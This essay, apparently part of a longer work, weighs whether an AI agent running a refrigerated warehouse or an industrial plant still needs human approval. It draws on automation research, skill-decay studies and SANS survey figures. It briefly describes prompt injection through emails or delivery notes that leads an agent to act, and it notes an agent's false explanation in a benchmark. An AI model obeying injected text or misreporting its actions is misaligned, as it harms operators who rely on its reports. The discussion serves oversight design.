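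Text from outside, such as an email or a delivery note, can contain hostile instructions that the agent then follows. A person who reviews the resulting proposal can question its purpose and phone the supposed sender. But she cannot stop actions that go ahead without her review, and the same text may fool her too, especially if the agent repeats it as fact. Narrowing the agent's permissions limits the damage in both cases.

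A validator checks actions against the goal and limits that people gave it, so it can't detect when those are out of date. Suppose the agent has to minimise the electricity bill while keeping the fish below −18 °C, and the warehouse then takes on a customer whose contract requires −20 °C. Every action still passes and the bill falls, but two months later the customer rejects a delivery. Somebody has to notice the mismatch, though not necessarily the person who approves each setpoint. A monthly review may work better, since a manager deciding whether −25 °C is safe tonight has little reason to ask whether saving electricity is still the right aim.

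The owner's approval was never consent from everyone affected. The clinic that stores vaccines in the warehouse has an interest in what happens when nobody answers the agent. The night guard has to agree to carry the vaccines, and neighbours may hear the compressors at three in the morning because electricity is cheap then. In a house, people who haven't agreed to the agent may plug in a heater or disconnect the thermostat. A frail parent may not know the agent exists, so silence isn't consent. The owner should ask these people before the agent starts, tell them how to stop it, and ask again when it gets new powers.

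A named person must also be accountable for any loss, with the duty to explain it to the customer and the authority to change the limit that allowed it. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to agree on roles and responsibilities with the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. In the warehouse, the refrigeration engineer who set the −25 °C limit could remain responsible for it even if nobody approves individual commands.

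Keeping an approval button may do less for accountability than it seems. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes the link between people's experience of controlling events and how responsible they feel for the outcome. A manager who taps "approve" 20 times a night may be formally responsible without feeling in control.

### Bainbridge's argument

The ability to run equipment by hand worried engineers long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and aircraft to argue that automation can make the operator's job harder. The argument runs as follows:

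1. The designer sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible.
2. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which includes the abnormal situations.
3. The routine work that disappeared was also the practice that kept the operator's skills and knowledge fresh.
4. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with less practice, usually when something is already wrong with the plant.

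Operators who don't practice lose both manual control skill and diagnostic knowledge. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots. The temperature, for example, swings above and below its target, and it is hard to tell whether the plant or the last correction caused the swings. Diagnostic knowledge fades because people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it.

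An operator who takes over also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A manager who wakes at 02:17 and has to decide by 02:32 has only 15 minutes to understand the situation and make the decision.

Watching a screen doesn't solve this. Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

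Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a door seal in the warehouse wears out, the compressors run longer and the air stays at −22 °C. The temperature looks normal until a hot afternoon, when the compressors have no capacity left. Bainbridge proposes that the automatic system watch for unusual changes as well as breached limits. In the warehouse, it would send an alert when compressor hours rise without a change in the weather or the deliveries.

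The loss of skill may take years to show. Bainbridge warned that supervisors who once controlled a plant by hand bring skills their successors can't be expected to have. The current warehouse manager ran the site before the agent arrived, so a successful takeover drill this year is weak evidence of how the next manager would do.

Rather than just keeping somebody at a screen, Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impossible. She says shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. She also says the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to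 intervene.

The paper is mostly argument supported by other people's studies, and control equipment has improved greatly since it was published. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained.

### Experiments on taking back control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the software highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups the software missed six of 30 conflicts over 90 minutes, and the students had to notice and fix them.

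Students whose software normally did everything took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, but the share they fixed did not differ significantly between the groups. Students were less likely to fix a missed conflict when their workload had been above their own average. This suggests that a storm is a bad time to hand control back to a busy operator.

A 12-second delay makes no difference in a cold store. But this software failed about every 15 minutes, so the students had good reason to stay alert. An agent that has passed its tests might go months without a failure that needs a person, and the delay could then be much longer.

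*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined the results of 18 experiments, points the same way. As Griffiths and colleagues summarise the results, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

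Researchers dispute whether the lumberjack effect is relevant to real plants. Jamieson and Skraaning question how the meta-analysis ranked degrees of automation and whether it applies to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that failing to find the effect in such a setting isn't a proper test of it. A chemical plant therefore faces a plausible risk of unknown size, which the site's own takeover drills can estimate better than either side's argument can.

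Better information may reduce the problem. Lecture slides from NASA propose transparency as a way to keep people aware of the situation without giving up the benefits of automation. A language model can help by explaining its actions in plain words, but only if the explanations are true, and one explanation in the robot benchmark was false.

The best evidence on how fast skills fade comes from medicine, so it is only an analogy:

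| Skill | Time without practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery on a simulator | 6 or 12 weeks | Slower, less accurate, more errors |
| Emergency airway care and defibrillation | 4 to 6 months | Performance declines |
| Microsurgery, learned by novices | 1 year | About 76% of the gain in speed and 68% of the reduction in errors remain |

The first result comes from two studies in *Surgery and technical skill decay*, the second from *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, and the third from *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*. The 68% figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 25% to 92%. If refrigeration skills fade at a similar pace, yearly drills are too infrequent for emergency steps, and a drill every three months would be a reasonable start.

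When automation hands control back to people, a lack of training in manual control can contribute to an accident. In 2009, the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. The accident report, cited in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. Industry guidelines now recommend that pilots practise manual flying regularly.

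### How many plants could run by hand

The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes an industry coalition's report that said only 15% of respondents' organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure, which circulated in November 2026, came from the annual survey of industrial control security by SANS (2026), a company that sells security training.

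SANS surveyed 696 practitioners and, according to Zorz, asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. Most of the remaining 11% presumably said they could not.

So the survey doesn't show that 85% of plants would fail. The 40% may be more worrying, because those organisations have apparently never found out whether theirs would. Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, said, "An untested assumption is not a capability." The answers are self-assessments, and Hinton points out that seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

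Senior security executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office networks were fully compromised, and 62% were counting on manual controls for a time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the executives answered a different question and were a smaller group of unstated size. But they also said that plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant by hand, were required to attend only 58% of incident exercises.

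An earlier SANS survey (2023) found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. An organisation can have such a plan without being able to follow it for two days, so the difference between 56% and 15% is not evidence that skills declined.

The survey was about cyberattacks, and losing an agent is usually less serious. If only the agent stops, the regulatory control still holds the warehouse at its setpoint, and the manager chooses the setpoints herself. If an attack also disables the central control system, someone has to start compressors and move valves by hand. CISA and its partners ask for a failsafe that returns any AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control. An owner who relies on manual control should test it for as long as it might be needed.

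### What removing the person gains

The clearest gain is speed. In the vaccine-room example, asking three people in turn before starting the backup unit let the room reach about 7.3 °C instead of 3.5 °C. With a leaking pipe or a reactor that has lost its cooling, the time saved can prevent damage entirely.

Night cover is probably the biggest gain for small sites. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a screen all the time takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees, or about five after holidays and sickness. Few cold stores would pay for that. Comparing an unsupervised agent with an alert expert would therefore make the agent look worse than it is, because the realistic alternative at night is a manager who is asleep but can be phoned, or a fixed setpoint that nobody adjusts.

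Software can also read every sensor in every cycle, even after hundreds of quiet nights. The half-hour limit suggests that a person can't stay that attentive. Software also doesn't get tired and press the wrong button. Simple logic could have blocked the operator's mistake that led to the ammonia release in Alabama. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that automated aids have significantly improved safety in aviation.

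Staff may also gain. Bainbridge described monitoring without real control as one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. A manager who no longer gets requests at night sleeps better and probably makes better decisions the next day.

Much of what is gained by removing the person doesn't require a language model. A leak sensor wired to a valve responds quickly, and an alarm system monitors steadily. The model adds the ability to handle situations that nobody programmed, but it also makes most of its mistakes in those situations. Human variability causes some errors, but *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that it is also an asset that procedures, training and automation all depend on. An operator who departs from the procedure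 may be making an error, or may have noticed that the procedure doesn't fit the situation.

### Agent alone, person alone or both together

No published trial of a language-model agent in a building or plant seems to have compared the agent alone, an operator alone and the two together on the same equipment. Such a trial could settle the question. The results for ion sources come closest, but people supervised the agent, so the results don't show how it would do alone.

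Studies of older kinds of automation favour sharing the work between person and computer. In *Task partitioning effects*, a 2014 study of semi-automated human–machine performance, people had to track, monitor and find targets at the same time, and the computer helped only with the targets. Their tracking was worst when they did everything themselves. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they made the final decision on each target than when the computer handled the targets entirely. Johnson (2025) cites laboratory work from 2004 in which intermediate automation did better than fully manual or fully automatic control. But the people in these studies were busy with the task throughout, unlike a manager who gets two requests a month.

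The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI combinations, whose main results appear in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Working together improved performance by about 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but reduced it by about 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Adding a person to an agent that outperforms them can therefore make the average result worse, perhaps because the person overrides correct decisions.

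Later work suggests that the AI's errors aren't the only cause. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that included a supposed AI, which a human expert was secretly controlling. The all-human teams still did better, especially on hard tasks. People seem to have coordinated less well with a teammate they believed was a machine. If so, a more accurate agent would not remove the problem by itself.

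Average performance can still be the wrong measure for equipment, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them are wrong, and each wrong decision costs €500. A reviewer stops 12 of the wrong decisions but also rejects 29 good ones, each of which would have saved €20.

| | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
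| Right outcomes | 980 | 963 |
| Loss from wrong decisions | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| Loss from needless rejections | – | €580 |
| Reviewer's time, at €3 per decision | – | €3,000 |
| Total | €10,000 | €7,580 |

The agent and reviewer together are less accurate than the agent alone, but they lose less money. In a study that counted only right and wrong outcomes, removing the reviewer would look like the better choice. Designers should check how such a study weighted errors before applying its results to compressors.

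### One decision at the refrigerated warehouse

The agent cools the fish store at noon. At half past four, it asks the manager to approve pausing the compressors through the evening, when electricity is expensive. The owner wants to know whether the agent could stop asking for approval. The figures are illustrative.

The agent proposes a pause on 300 evenings a year. A good pause saves €40. Six of the 300 are wrong because they would let the store warm too much, and each would damage €1,500 worth of fish. Without a check, the damage would total €9,000 a year.

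The manager stops four of the six wrong pauses. On 50 other evenings, a good pause is lost because she answers too late or says no by mistake. The owner could instead connect the delivery calendar, a door sensor and a probe inside a pallet, and have software cancel the pause whenever any of these showed a problem. That would happen on 30 evenings, including four of the six when the pause was wrong.

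| Yearly result | Manager approves each pause | Agent alone, with the new checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pauses stopped | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Damage from the other two | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Good pauses lost | 50, mostly through delay (€2,000) | 26, through needless cancellations (€1,040) |
| Manager's time or new sensors | €750 | €500 |
| Total | €5,750 | €4,540 |

Both arrangements stop four errors, but not the same four. The manager stops one pause because she hears that a compressor sounds wrong, and none of the new sensors would detect that sound. The software stops an error that she missed because she didn't know a loading door was open.

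The software does well here partly because a pause is optional and cancelling one costs only €40, so the checks can afford to cancel some needlessly. They would be a much worse substitute for the manager if the action were a remedy, such as starting the backup unit, because a needless cancellation could then ruin the vaccines.

On these figures, removing her approval saves €1,210 a year, but they include only what the log records. Suppose she usually walks through the store before answering, and twice a year she spots a problem, such as ice building up behind a door, in time to avoid a €900 repair. If she stops walking through the store once the requests stop, the company pays an extra €1,800 a year for repairs. Removing her approval then costs the company €590 a year overall, but nothing in the log connects the repairs with the change.

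A weekly half-hour inspection would cost €975 at the same hourly rate. If it found the same problems, the agent's total would be €5,515, or €235 less than with her approval. The two totals are effectively equal, since one spoiled load more or less changes the result by €1,500.

The owner can find out beforehand how much the log leaves out. For one season, the manager could keep a notebook of everything she notices because a request took her into the store. If she mostly answers by phone and the notebook stays nearly empty, the agent can stop asking and little will be lost. If the notebook fills up, the weekly inspection should run for a few months before the agent stops asking, because an inspection that people skip in a busy week won't replace her walks. In either case, she should choose the setpoints herself for one evening a month so that she can still do it when the agent fails.
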